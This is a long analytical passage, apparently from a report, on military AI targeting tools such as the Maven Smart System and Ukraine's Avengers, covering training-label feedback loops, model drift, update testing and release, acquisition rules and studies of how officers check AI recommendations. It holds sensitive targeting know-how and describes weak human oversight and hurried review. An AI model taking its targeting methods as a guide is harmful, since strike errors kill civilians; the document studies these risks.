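Review helps in both cases, since without it 20 per cent of the labels would be false. But less careful reviewers make the model look better to a commander who watches only the confirmation rate, which would rise from 84 to 90 per cent while the model's true accuracy stayed at 80 per cent. If reviewers confirmed 95 per cent of all outputs, right or wrong, the false share would return to 20 per cent, the same as with no review.

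The rejections are less accurate than the confirmations. A quarter of them, or two-fifths with the less careful reviewers, are of real launchers, which the next model would learn to ignore. Developers value rejections because they identify the model's mistakes, so these errors affect the examples developers expect to be most useful.

Whether the errors follow a pattern also matters. Training on enough data will partly average them out if the eight false confirmations are a random mix of buses, sheds and shadows. But if all eight are water tankers with a long cylinder on the back, the model will learn to classify water tankers as launchers. Patterned errors are likely when people review a model's suggestions, because a vehicle that the model misclassifies as a launcher often looks like one to a tired analyst too. The 40 and 70 per cent figures are invented, and real rates will depend on the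 reviewers' training and how much time they have.

### Objects that nobody labels

Operators can judge only what the software shows them. If the model overlooks a launcher under a net, they have no detection to confirm or reject. Developers commonly treat everything outside the labelled boxes in a training image as background, so if they train on that image, the overlooked launcher becomes an example of empty ground. The next model will then be more likely to overlook launchers under nets.

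In *The Selective Labels Problem*, Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017) studied this kind of gap in bail decisions. A judge who jails a defendant never finds out whether that person would have returned for trial, so the records show outcomes only for released defendants. An algorithm may look accurate on those records, but nobody knows how it would do on the defendants who were jailed. Their partial solution uses differences in how strict judges are. If courts assign similar cases to strict and lenient judges, the lenient judges' records show what happens to some of the people a strict judge would have jailed.

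A headquarters has the same gap because it examines the places it strikes far more closely than the ones it leaves alone. The outdated entry for the school in Minab became public because a missile hit the school, while similar entries for buildings that nobody struck may still be in the database. In *Losing the Loop*, an essay that presents no measurements, Annett and Giordano (2026) argue that staff often see the effects of a decision through the same data systems that informed it, so they infer the outcome instead of observing it. Switching off an inaccurate algorithm, as operators at the XVIII Airborne Corps did, also stops the corrections that developers would need to fix it.

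Published accuracy figures also tend to leave out misses. CSIS gives a false-positive rate of 1.6 per cent for Zvook, a Ukrainian network of microphones that identifies aircraft and drones by sound, but not the share of drones the network misses. The Ukrainian ministry, however, says its video system detects 70 per cent of all enemy targets. In an earlier statement, reported by UNITED24 Media, the figure was 70 per cent of "unique enemy equipment units", which would exclude infantry.

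Calculating either figure requires a count of the targets the software missed, and the ministry has not explained how it got one. If it checked the software against what human observers spotted, the result could be too high. Suppose 100 tanks are present and people spot 80. The software finds 56 of those 80, or 70 per cent, but only four of the 20 that people missed, so it has found 60 per cent of all the tanks.

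### When past detections decide where to look

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2018) shows mathematically how such gaps can grow. A police department sends patrols where its records show the most crime. The patrols find crime there and add it to the records, so the department sends even more patrols. Adding crimes reported by the public reduces the distortion but doesn't remove it.

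Suppose two valleys contain equal numbers of hidden vehicles, and drones have so far found six in the northern valley and five in the southern one. Each day, the headquarters sends all ten of its flights to the valley with more detections, and each flight finds one more vehicle. After 30 days, the record shows 306 vehicles in the north and still five in the south. A model trained on the drones' images would also have learned mostly from northern terrain.

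A feature of VEZHA, Ukraine's video system, could cause a milder version of this. According to CSIS, the system's algorithms rank live streams by the number and intensity of events in them and give low priority to flights over relatively empty fields. This is a reasonable way to use a limited number of analysts, but when the model fails to detect well-camouflaged guns in a field, it ranks the stream as if the field were empty, so fewer people watch the stream and correct the model.

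Ensign and colleagues propose giving less weight to finds from places that patrols visit often, so that the record reflects how much there is to find instead of how often someone looked. A headquarters can also send a few drone flights to places that the software ranks low. Some of these flights will find nothing, and a commander short of drones will be tempted to cancel them first.

### Models that learn from their own output

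The detections that operators confirm are partly the model's own output, since the model selected which objects to show and suggested the labels. Shumailov and colleagues (2024) studied the extreme case, in which people play no part. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, they trained language models on text from earlier models, over several generations. Rare kinds of text disappeared first, and eventually the output became repetitive or meaningless. The equivalent in a headquarters would be a model that still recognises common launchers but not unusual ones.

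Reviewers reduce this danger even if they make mistakes. In tests on a mathematical task and news summaries, Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (*Beyond Model Collapse*, 2025) found that filtering a model's output through an imperfect checker could prevent the decline. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) analyses a simple statistical model. Training it on checked output helps at first, but over many rounds it moves towards whatever the checker treats as correct. Unless the checker is perfect, the improvement stops and may reverse.

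These results transfer only in part. Each new satellite image contains new information about the world, even if a model labeled it, whereas text from a model contains none. Still, the point about checkers applies to the label example. If a group of reviewers always mistakes water tankers for launchers, further retraining on their answers will make the model agree with them more closely, and they will confirm a larger share of its flags.

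### When the enemy changes

Avengers' first models learned to recognise Russian vehicles in video from fixed roadside cameras. When Russian forces withdrew from northern Ukraine, vehicles stopped moving freely along most of those roads, so this skill became much less useful. The team had to start again with drone footage, in which objects appeared at different sizes and from many angles.

Drift also occurs when the enemy alters the objects a model has to recognise. Russian crews fit tanks with cages, improvised armour and camouflage, and CEPA notes that a model trained on older data may then fail to recognise one as a tank. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence says in *12 000 enemy targets are detected by the Ukrainian military weekly* that it continues to train Avengers with new data to handle difficult cases, such as tanks camouflaged in forests.

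Operators notice some kinds of drift more easily than others. If the enemy starts using decoys, the model raises more false alarms and operators reject more of them, and developers can see those rejections in the data. If the enemy starts using camouflage nets, the model detects fewer tanks, which headquarters staff could mistake for a withdrawal.

CSIS reports that when Russia introduces a new type of drone, Zvook's team needs about a week to collect enough recordings of it, and then updates all the stations remotely. If a new type appeared every four weeks, the model would be out of date at least a quarter of the time. Changes in sound are also easier to keep up with than changes in appearance, because a drone cannot easily hide its engine noise, while a crew can change a tank's outline in an afternoon.

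Part of the drift is a reaction to the model. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) named this *Performative Prediction*: a prediction that changes what it predicts. In their notation, θ stands for a model's weights and D(θ) for the data that the world produces once people use that model. Developers who retrain after each reaction choose

θₜ₊₁ = the θ with the lowest average error on data from D(θₜ).

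The next model therefore fits the world as it responded to the previous one. Perdomo and colleagues proved that this process converges if the error measure is smooth and strongly convex and the world reacts only mildly to changes in the model. But an enemy trying to defeat the model may react strongly, and the error measures of large neural networks don't meet the first condition. Even a stable model may be poor, because it could be the best possible detector for a battlefield where the enemy has already hidden everything the model can find.

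### Forgetting other theatres

Fine-tuning on new examples can erase what a model learned from old ones. McCloskey and Cohen described this effect in simple neural networks in 1989 and called it catastrophic interference. A model uses the same weights for many tasks, so training it on desert images also changes the weights it uses to find launchers in forests. In a hypothetical case, a model finds 85 per cent of launchers in both settings. After two months of training on corrections from operators in Iran, it finds 93 per cent in the desert and 65 per cent in the forest. The operators see only the improvement, so the loss goes unnoticed until another headquarters uses the model in forested terrain.

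Developers can limit forgetting by mixing old examples into each round of training, though this takes more computing and means keeping the old data. They can also maintain separate models. Floyd told C4ISRNET that Project Maven expected to have algorithms tailored to different regions, and the Avengers team's small models follow a similar idea. Separate models take more work to maintain. Covering every combination of five regions, four kinds of sensor and two seasons would take 40 models, each needing labels and tests, and someone must choose the right one when a drone flies from snow-covered hills to a bare valley.

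CSET, the Georgetown centre that published Probasco's study, recommends that commanders set the time, place and context in which their forces may use a decision-support system, and that units regularly renew their certification to use it. Under these recommendations, a model fine-tuned and approved for use in Iran would have to be checked on Korean terrain before forces could use it in Korea.

### What better labels cost

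The most direct check on reviewers who defer to the model is a blind second label, in which another analyst labels the same image without seeing the model's answer or the first reviewer's. In the example where reviewers confirm 40 per cent of wrong flags, suppose the second analyst accepts 95 per cent of the real launchers and 10 per cent of the false ones. If developers keep only the labels on which both agree, about 72 real launchers and 0.8 false ones remain, and the false share falls from 9.5 per cent to about 1 per cent. This takes roughly twice the labour and loses about four real launchers. The gain will be smaller if both analysts tend to mistake the same objects for launchers.

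Staff can find a model's misses by auditing a random sample of the images it did not flag, but this takes a long time because misses are rare. Suppose the model leaves 100,000 image tiles unflagged and 100 of them contain a vehicle. A random sample of 2,000 tiles would include about two of those vehicles, so staff could conclude only that the total is probably between 12 and 360. A sample of 50,000 would include about 50 and give a fair estimate, but checking it at ten seconds a tile would take 139 hours. Staff can save time by sampling more heavily from tiles that scored just below the cut-off and correcting the estimate for the uneven sampling, but they will then find fewer of the vehicles in tiles that the model scored lowest.

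A held-out test set consists of labelled images that developers never use for training, so a model cannot do well on it by memorising the answers. The Avengers team keeps one that does not overlap with its main dataset. It includes pictures of a particular tank in different colours, in camouflage, hidden in bushes and under anti-drone nets. Developers must withhold some of their best images from training for this purpose, and add new ones whenever the enemy changes its methods. They should also divide the data by flight instead of by frame, or nearly identical pictures of one tank will end up in both the training and test sets.

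If three analysts call an object a launcher and two call it a crane, developers can label it 60 per cent launcher instead of using the majority's answer. Training on such labels teaches the model to give less certain scores to ambiguous objects, and those scores may better reflect the real uncertainty. An officer choosing targets still needs a yes or a no, so the software has to keep the operational decision separate from the training label.

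Developers can also give more weight to more accurate reviewers. Dawid and Skene showed in 1979 how to estimate each observer's error rate from the pattern of agreement among several observers, even when nobody knows the right answers. Under the standard formula for independent reviewers, someone who is right 90 per cent of the time gets a weight of ln(0.9/0.1), or 2.2, and someone who is right 60 per cent of the time gets 0.4. One reviewer at 90 per cent therefore outweighs five at 60 per cent who all disagree. But the method can mislead when reviewers share a mistake, because it treats their agreement as evidence of skill and gives less weight to the one analyst who correctly identified a water tanker. A reviewer's rank can't replace a measured error rate, and someone who is good at identifying ships may not be good at identifying launchers.

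A headquarters with only a few spare analyst hours each week should probably use them on unflagged images first. Second labels and weighting improve the model's answers about objects it has already found, and operators will notice at least some of the errors about those objects in their daily work. They can't notice a gun that the model missed, because it never appears on the screen.

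## How updates are tested and released while the system is in use

A headquarters can't pause strike planning for a software update, so staff keep working in MSS while engineers install it. A faulty version can therefore affect a real target list within minutes. The amount and kind of testing an update needs depend on which part of the software has changed.

### What can change overnight

| What changes | How it can go wrong | A suitable test |
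|---|---|---|
| Data feed | The owner of a source switches its altitudes from feet to metres | Compare a sample with the source, and reject implausible values |
| Interface | A new layout pushes the date of the last check off the screen | Watch operators work through realistic cases |
| Rule | An age limit meant for warehouses also applies to hospitals | Try cases just above and below the limit, and count the entries that change status |
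| Model | A detector improves in desert and gets worse in forest | Score it on labelled images it has never seen, separately for each terrain |
| Prompt | A request for shorter summaries makes a language model drop caveats | Run each report several times, since the wording varies, and look for missing facts |

Parts of the system that pass their own tests can still cause trouble together. Suppose the map shows detections that score above 0.7, and the old model produces 400 of them a day. A new model may be just as good at telling launchers from buses but score everything higher, so that 900 detections appear each day. The headquarters then needs a higher cut-off, even though nobody has changed the display rule. Engineers therefore also have to test the whole chain, from image to proposed strike, with the order blocked before it reaches a gun.

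### Regression tests and the silent run

Software engineers usually start with regression tests, which are fixed cases with known answers that a computer reruns after every change. A headquarters can add a case for each mistake it has made. After Minab, one case could be a naval compound that a new fence has divided, and the software would pass only if it flagged the old entry. These tests take minutes, which suits overnight work, but they cover only failures that somebody has already thought of. Developers also see the same cases repeatedly and tend to produce software that does especially well on them.

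In a silent run, the new version receives the same live data as the old one, but the staff see only the old version's output. If each version classifies 10,000 objects as launchers or not, and the two agree on 9,700, analysts need to examine only the other 300. If the new version is right about 200 of those and the old one about 100, the update gains 100 correct answers, or one percentage point of accuracy. Checking only the disagreements saves a great deal of labour, but it can't reveal a mistake that both versions make, such as calling the same water tanker a launcher.

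Engineers must stop the silent version from writing to the record or sending messages, or a gun crew could receive the same order twice. A silent run can't show how people will react to output they never see. In the earlier example, it would have shown that the badly chosen age limit produced 700 red entries, but not that planners would start to ignore the colour.

### Staged release, monitoring and rollback

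Companies that make consumer software often release an update to a random few per cent of users first. That works badly for a common operating picture, because two officers at neighbouring desks could see different maps of the same harbour. Updating one headquarters at a time makes more sense. Starting with a quiet headquarters is less risky, but the new version may never face a load there heavy enough to break it.

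After the release, engineers watch for signs of trouble, such as a jump in rejected labels or a feed that has stopped. They should agree before the release on what would make them withdraw the update, because in a busy week they can easily find reasons to delay. Rare faults take time to find. If a flaw affects one recommendation in 1,000, a headquarters that handles 1,000 recommendations has a 63 per cent chance of encountering it at least once, and the flaw will be found only if someone recognises it.

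Engineers can roll back to the previous version in minutes if they have kept it ready, but this doesn't undo what the new version wrote to the record or recall orders already sent to the guns. For example, an update might match detections to entries over too great a distance and merge 60 pairs of launchers into single entries in two days. Rollback would prevent further wrong merges by that update, but the 60 wrong entries would stay in the record until someone separated them.

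### A log of versions

To find those 60 entries, staff need a log of which version produced each result. If engineers change parts of the system separately, the log has to identify the model, prompt, rules and data used for each result, not just a version number for the whole system. It should also keep any warnings shown on the officer's screen and the output itself, because a language model may answer the same prompt differently the next time.

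A log of changes to the tool lets investigators reconstruct what an officer saw when making a decision. For example, an officer might approve a strike at six in the morning, and an engineer might add a red warning to old entries at nine. Without a log, investigators who open the entry at noon will see the warning and may blame the officer for ignoring it. A log is harder to keep when a supplier hosts the model, because the supplier can alter the model without changing its name, so the contract has to require notice of every change.

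### The Software Acquisition Pathway

American rules require some of these steps and leave others to each program. The Department of Defense's main rules for custom software are in Instruction 5000.87, *Operation of the Software Acquisition Pathway* (2020). A program must put a first usable version into operation, with appropriate operational testing, within a year of first committing money to development. After that, it must deliver new capabilities at least once a year. The guidance on the Defense Acquisition University's *Software Acquisition* page still included the one-year rule in June 2026.

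The Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA) warns that software which is safe, secure and easy to upgrade needs a lot of design and verification work before its first release. A year leaves little time for that work. IDA estimates that a military project can produce at most about 28,000 "equivalent" lines of code in under a year. Counting equivalent lines gives reused code less weight than new code.

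Before development starts, the program needs a test strategy that identifies its independent testers. It also needs an agreement that commits real users to take part and specifies who decides when a version is ready. Once the software is in use, the Department of Defense instruction calls for automated tests and continuous monitoring as far as practicable, and users judge at least once a year whether the software is worth the investment. Under separate department guidance, operational tests of later releases are scaled to their risk. The instruction itself doesn't require a silent run, a staged release, a rollback plan or a minimum number of trials. Programs also report data twice a year, which the department uses to judge how well the pathway works, not to oversee the programs.

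The pathway may not govern MSS. It is for custom software developed for the department, but Stanley called MSS "Palantir's software-as-a-service product" in the public demonstration that DefenseScoop described. If the Pentagon buys MSS as a commercial service, the pathway might apply only to the parts that engineers build specially for the military, or to none of it. It is unclear which route the new program of record follows.

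### Permission to run on the network

An authorization to operate (ATO) is an authorizing official's permission for software to run on a military network. Traditionally, the official reviews the system at one point in time, and a major change can require another review. With a continuous authorization, the official approves how the team builds, tests and monitors software, and the team can then release new versions without a fresh review of each. Under the pathway instruction, programs are to design their automated security tests to support continuous authorization, or at least faster approval, as far as practicable.

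Continuous authorization makes frequent updates possible, including urgent security patches. But an authorization to operate concerns risks such as intrusion and data leaks, so a detector that labels buses as launchers could still have one. A former senior defence official doubted that the hurried Maven Smart System transition had dealt even with security, asking DefenseScoop, "How do they know that the system is secure as it should be?"

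### The operational test office

The Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) independently judges whether a system works in realistic use. Congress created the office in 1983. The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, recalls that before then the M16 rifle had failed in combat after inadequate testing. Under the software pathway, DOT&E approves the test strategy and operational test plans of programs on its oversight list, and assesses whether the results show that the software is effective. For programs not on the list, the official who approves the program's plans also approves its test strategy.

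Hegseth ordered the office to shrink in May 2025. In his memo, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), he blamed "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" for slowing the delivery of weapons. *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), from Congress's audit agency, GAO, lists 89 authorised civilian posts in May 2025, 30 in June and 45 by January 2026. Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) gives a starting figure of 126, so published percentages for the cut differ. The land warfare team went from 19 posts to five.

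DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational testing office, had 265 programs on its oversight list in fiscal 2024 and 173 a year later. Some of the programs removed had finished testing or merged with others, and DOT&E decided that others no longer needed its oversight. Remaining staff told the Government Accountability Office (GAO) that they had more programs to cover, some of them outside their expertise. A stoppage on a support contract also disrupted access to test data for about two months. GAO found that the changes had streamlined some processes but reduced the office's capacity. It warned of a greater risk that weapons would reach troops with undocumented faults, but did not identify a case of this.

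In his March memo, Feinberg promised "rigorous testing and evaluation standards" for MSS, but no test results appear to be public. Some presumably exist, since MORSE Corporation ran continuous tests during the XVIII Airborne Corps' exercises. Outsiders also can't easily find out whether DOT&E supervises the program, because DOT&E's *T&E Oversight List* (2026), dated 2 July, can be opened only with a Defense Department access card. The Office of the Under Secretary of War for Research and Engineering has developed a survey with DOT&E about how programs test software under the pathway, but the office will not attribute results to particular programs.

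On 30 July DOT&E also removed the links to 25 years of its annual reports, which POGO says appears to violate federal law. The group found the files still on the website in mid-August and published its own copies. A defence official said that adversaries could use AI to profile American weaknesses from such material, according to Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026). That concern is reasonable for a description of how to defeat a particular weapon, but the Pentagon could publish how many trials MSS had undergone, and who ran them, without revealing how to fool it.

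### Thirty days for a new model

In the AI strategy that the Department of War (2026) issued on 9 January, Hegseth tells the CDAO to arrange with suppliers for the latest models to reach the forces within 30 days of their public release. Delivery within that time is to be a primary criterion when the department buys models. He lists ATOs and "test and evaluation and certification" among the areas where the department must remove blockers, and writes that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

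In thirty days, a team that has prepared its test cases in advance could complete the regression tests and perhaps two weeks of silent running. But the thirty days begin at public release, so any time spent getting the model onto a classified network leaves less time for testing.

The strategy also creates a monthly Barrier Removal Board, which can waive any requirement not set by statute. A department rule requiring a silent run or a minimum number of trials would probably qualify for a waiver. The board answers to the under secretary for research and engineering. The under secretary's directorate includes the CDAO and, under the March memo, was also to authorize MSS. One directorate could therefore release an update, accept its security risks and waive rules on testing it. The NGA had previously handled both oversight and authorization, so this concentration of authority isn't entirely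 new.

Hegseth wants to judge success by whether the military puts tools in operators' hands, gathers feedback "within days not years" and updates the tools faster than the enemy can adapt. He told the CDAO to measure how much people use each AI system and how it affects missions, and to base future funding mainly on those two measures. Usage is easy to count but is weak evidence of accuracy, because staff may open an app often for its quick and confident answers.

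### What the pathway leaves out for AI

In *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, Lugo and Davis (2026) examined whether the software pathway gives a program office enough direction to buy AI. They devised a hypothetical program whose software combines imagery, radar and intercepted signals into targeting recommendations for a person to approve. They traced this program and an ordinary flight-planning program through the pathway's planning phase and considered five concerns in each.

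They coded the guidance on each concern as Explicit if it contained a direct requirement, role or decision trigger. Partial meant that the guidance was relevant but too general for programs to apply consistently, and Absent meant that it offered nothing meaningful. The targeting program received these codes:

| Concern | Code | What is missing or weak |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Explicit | The detail on AI is in separate CDAO guidance |
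| Data | Partial | Minimum standards for the origin, labelling and versions of training data |
| Security and traceability | Partial | A record linking each release to its data, model and settings |
| Management after release | Partial | Triggers for retraining or renewed authorization |
| Human oversight | Partial | A mandatory document or review gate |

The existing rules were generally sufficient for the flight planner, which suggests that the gaps are specific to AI. For example, without a record of what went into each release, a team may not be able to tell whether a targeting failure came from a bug, poisoned training data or a compromised model. It also may not know which earlier configuration is safe to restore. Without set conditions for reauthorizing the system, the team may treat a new model as a routine software update.

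The department had already published principles on accountability and on people's ability to disengage a system. But the pathway requires no plan for carrying them out, and no review has to confirm before development begins that a person can override the software. A program office could complete all the mandatory documents and still field a targeting tool without documented limits on its use.

The author with experience in defence acquisition did all the coding, and another analyst might have coded the documents differently. The study also covers planning documents, not what programs do in practice. The Explicit code for testing looks generous because it depends on guidance outside the core instruction. Lugo and Davis accept that an office that overlooks this guidance may test AI like ordinary software. They compiled their documents in November 2025. Two months later, Hegseth's strategy required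 the CDAO to align all existing AI policy guidance with the new push for speed, so the guidance behind the one Explicit code may change.

Their remedy is a branch of the pathway for AI programs, in which plans must state, for example, the conditions that should trigger retraining or rollback. This would make the steps harder to forget, but a team can write a section on rollback without ever having practised one.

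### How many clean trials are enough

A team can complete every document and still not know how often its tool fails. If the tool fails with probability p in each independent trial, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the upper limit on p at 95 per cent confidence. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the limit is approximately

p = 3/n.

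Testers need about 3,000 trials without a failure to show that a tool fails less than once in 1,000 cases. If the tool fails once, they need about 4,700 trials in all.

A standard of one failure in 1,000 is not especially strict, since it would allow 13 failures over the 13,000 targets that Stanley reported for the Iran campaign. After 300 trials without a failure, the true rate could still be as high as one in 100, which would mean 130 failures over the same targets.

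Checking the results of 3,000 trials at five minutes each takes 250 hours. If a new version arrives every three weeks, two people working full time would finish just as the next one appears. They would have ample time in the XVIII Airborne Corps' 90-day cycles. Transcom's team wrote one app within 24 hours, and nobody could finish that many checks before its first use.

The trials also have to be independent and resemble real use. Three thousand images of 30 sites may provide little more evidence than 30 trials, and 30 trials without a failure show only that the failure rate is below about 10 per cent. A regression set doesn't count towards the 3,000 trials, because developers adjust the software until it passes.

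Testers don't have to repeat every trial after each change. If engineers alter only the colour of old entries, the interface needs a new test, but earlier trials of the detector remain valid. If they replace the model, its trials must start again from zero. The model needs more trials than any other part, and under the 30-day rule it is also the part the department is in the greatest hurry to replace. Testers can use a silent run to find out with far fewer checks whether the new model is better than the old one, but they may not know the old model's failure rate.

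### The case for speed

Staff keep using the unfixed version while testers examine a fix. Each extra week of testing the Air Force's threat-warning tool, for instance, would have left special operations crews with the slower method. The older processes also had errors, such as those behind the Belgrade strike, which involved no AI.

Releasing a fix without testing it first can lead to fewer mistakes if staff quickly notice any new flaw it introduces. Suppose a known flaw causes a mistake on one target in 1,000. At the Iran campaign's average of about 340 targets a day, that is roughly one mistake every three days, or about five during a two-week test of the fix. Suppose also that an untested fix has a one in ten chance of introducing a worse flaw, which affects one target in 100, or 3.4 a day. Skipping the test would then cause about one mistake on average if staff notice the new flaw and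 roll back the fix within three days (0.1 × 3 × 3.4), but about ten if they take 30 days to notice.

The probabilities are invented, but the result depends heavily on how quickly people would notice a bad update. People often notice a broken feed within hours, so engineers can usually repair it immediately and watch what happens. They may not notice for months that a model has begun to miss camouflaged guns, so its replacement should get the longer test even when operators are impatient for it. Meanwhile, staff can switch off the faulty feature or put a warning beside it within minutes, which gives testers time to examine the replacement.

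## How people check recommendations under time pressure

Some wrong recommendations will reach the officer who approves or refuses a strike, however well engineers test an update. To catch one, the officer needs enough time, information that did not come from the tool, the skill to judge it, and the authority to say no.

A review can look complete in the log and still protect nobody if the reviewer lacks time, current information, relevant expertise or the authority to stop a strike. An expert with 90 seconds to review a proposed strike on a warehouse may notice that the satellite image is two years old but be unable to get a newer one. Someone with an hour and yesterday's image may not realise that the white lines in the yard mark out a basketball court. An expert who recognises the court may object, then learn that a colleague on the next shift has approved the strike.

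Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) warn in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do it. At the least, they want an overseer to be able to take over when the AI fails. A more demanding aim is for the overseer to detect the AI's errors, and the most demanding is for the two to do better together than either would alone. A headquarters can't tell from a count of approvals whether its reviewers achieve any of these aims.

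### Checking an entry against itself

Independent information becomes harder to find once a headquarters adopts the tool as its system of record. An officer who doubts a recommendation in MSS will probably click on the target, which opens the entry that the recommendation came from. The recommendation will match that entry even if the entry is wrong.

A reviewer can test a source by asking whether it would look different if the entry were wrong. A new satellite image, a public map, or the opinion of an analyst who has not seen the entry would look different. A summary that a language model wrote from the entry would look the same, so it cannot confirm that the entry is right.

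Rosen and Anderson-Samways add in *AI Decision Support Systems* that these tools shape a decision before a human takes part in it. For example, an officer choosing among three ways to strike a shed is no longer deciding whether to strike it.

### The Patriot and the Vincennes

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three people. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, attribute the accidents partly to failures in the Patriot's automated tracking and in the system that tells friendly aircraft from enemy ones. They describe an error in an automated aid that led to a series of human and machine failures, in units that routinely defaulted to the automated settings. The Patriot system classified the Tornado as a missile that homes in on radars. A British inquiry found that the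 Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire.

A targeting cell rarely has to decide as fast as a Patriot crew facing an apparent missile. It plans most strikes a day or more ahead and runs short of time mainly because it has so many targets to process. Its commander can therefore give reviewers more time by adding staff or accepting fewer targets, which the Patriot crew could not do. The Patriot units' habit of defaulting to automation is more relevant to a headquarters than their time pressure is, because an individual there may also accept a recommendation simply because everyone else does.

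People also make the opposite mistake and reject a system's output when it is correct. In 1988 the American cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) says that the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but that the crew rejected this under extreme stress. The Navy's investigation supports a narrower claim, that the system's data showed the aircraft climbing while crew members reported that it was descending. Psychologists use the term algorithm aversion for the tendency to reject an algorithm even when the evidence favours it, and a remedy for automation bias can make this tendency worse.

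### Experiments with aircraft pictures

Horowitz and Kahn looked for both tendencies among 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by their wings and tails, and practised five times with feedback. They then classified ten more aircraft, with seven or ten seconds for each. After most answers they received advice from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their minds. The instructions described the adviser either as extensively tested or as still in testing, and the advice was right or wrong at random.

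Participants changed their answers in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. The probability of changing after AI advice was about 20 per cent for people with the least background in AI, peaked at 25 per cent among those with some, and fell to 16 per cent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the peak to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

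But changing an answer isn't necessarily a mistake. On average, participants got 2.65 of the five practice aircraft right, barely better than chance, so it was reasonable for them to accept advice from an extensively tested adviser. The curve shows whom the advice influenced, but not who relied on it too much.

Kahn and colleagues came closer to measuring over-reliance when they repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey, using only the easier rounds, in which the picture contained enough information to check the answer. Cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9 per cent of trials, compared with 9.0 per cent for the comparison group. Those percentages appear to include trials in which the advice was right. When the advice was wrong, the rates were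 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for the comparison group, after adjusting for practice scores and other differences.

Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4 per cent of trials and the public in 45.1 per cent. These rates may not indicate strong algorithm aversion, because the comparison seems to include rounds in which the advice matched the cadet's first answer. A cadet who was right from the start and kept that answer would then count as having rejected correct advice. The number of trials suggests this. If 236 cadets each played five easier rounds and received AI advice in 44 per cent of rounds, they would produce about 519 trials, and the comparison contains 516. Kahn and colleagues caution that the measure cannot separate distrust from confidence in one's own answer.

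The cadets' resistance to wrong advice is encouraging for the Army, but the experiment doesn't establish that training caused it. Cadets had identified 77 per cent of the practice aircraft correctly, compared with 52 per cent for the public, and took the test three years after the public did. They also changed their answers nearly twice as often when told the adviser had been extensively tested. Kahn and colleagues treat this as well-calibrated trust. But the "extensively tested" adviser was wrong as often as the other one, so the cadets were responding to the claim about testing. Operators are in a similar position when a supplier tells them that a model has passed its tests.

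### Experiments with strikes and shooting

The largest study with military personnel used a task much closer to the work of a targeting cell. Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky built a replica of a targeting tool and tested it on 2,015 Israeli military personnel in two experiments (*Black Box Warfare*, 2026). Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the tool, especially if the strike would cause heavy collateral damage. Shereshevsky's *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) reports that this difference disappeared when the information was more detailed. The team found no evidence of automation bias, though Shereshevsky stresses that this is a single study with clear limitations.

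The result counts against the common assumption that soldiers will approve whatever a machine proposes, but it doesn't show that they can identify the bad proposals. If reviewers refused one proposal in five at random, they would approve fewer strikes, but the same share of those strikes would be mistakes. According to the abstract, reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), explanations promoted "more thoughtful evaluations". If those explanations come from an outdated entry, they will also make a bad recommendation more convincing.

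In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues had 81 trainee officers in Australia control a simulated remote gun. Each watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds and decided whether to shoot a person who approached friendly troops. Some clips carried labels that imitated the output of vision software, and some of those labels were wrong. Neither correct nor wrong labels had a statistically significant effect on the decisions. In one series of clips, participants were much less likely to decide correctly when the person held a camera instead of a rifle, and correct labels did not measurably help them.

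Dobos and colleagues had warned the trainees that the labels might be wrong, which may be why the trainees ignored them. The sample of 81 may also have been too small to detect a modest effect. The main difference between these trainees and headquarters staff is that the trainees could see the person for themselves. Staff who review a building from a label, a summary and one overhead image have much less evidence of their own to compare with the software's.

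*AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) describes a conjoint experiment with more senior officers, in which a researcher varies several features of an invented system at random to estimate how much each one matters. Paul Lushenko of the US Army War College ran it in October 2023 with officers at the Army and Naval War Colleges. He found that their trust in AI for strategic decisions depended on a combination of technical, operational and oversight considerations. *Trust but Verify*, from the Modern War Institute, reports a survey with a similar design that drew nearly 100 usable responses from a convenience sample, meaning officers who were easy to reach rather than representative. Both studies asked officers what they would trust, but an officer who prefers a closely supervised system can still approve its proposals too quickly when tired.

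These experiments mostly tested how people respond when a system gives them advice. Kahn and colleagues note that they could not measure errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the system raised no alert. In a targeting cell, for example, an operator might fail to look for a school because the map doesn't show one.

### Lavender

The best-known claims about review times in war concern Lavender, the Israeli system that marked people in Gaza as suspected militants. In April 2024 the magazine +972 reported, from interviews with Israeli intelligence officers, that staff often spent about 20 seconds reviewing a target, mainly to confirm that the person was a man. Its sources said that the role of human personnel in judging who was a militant "was pushed aside", as quoted in The Foreign Service Journal (2026). *Black Box Warfare* puts the number of targets in the early weeks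 of the campaign at more than 37,000, according to an excerpt in a reader's comment on Schneier on Security. Reviewing 37,000 targets would take about 206 hours at 20 seconds each and more than 6,000 hours at ten minutes each.

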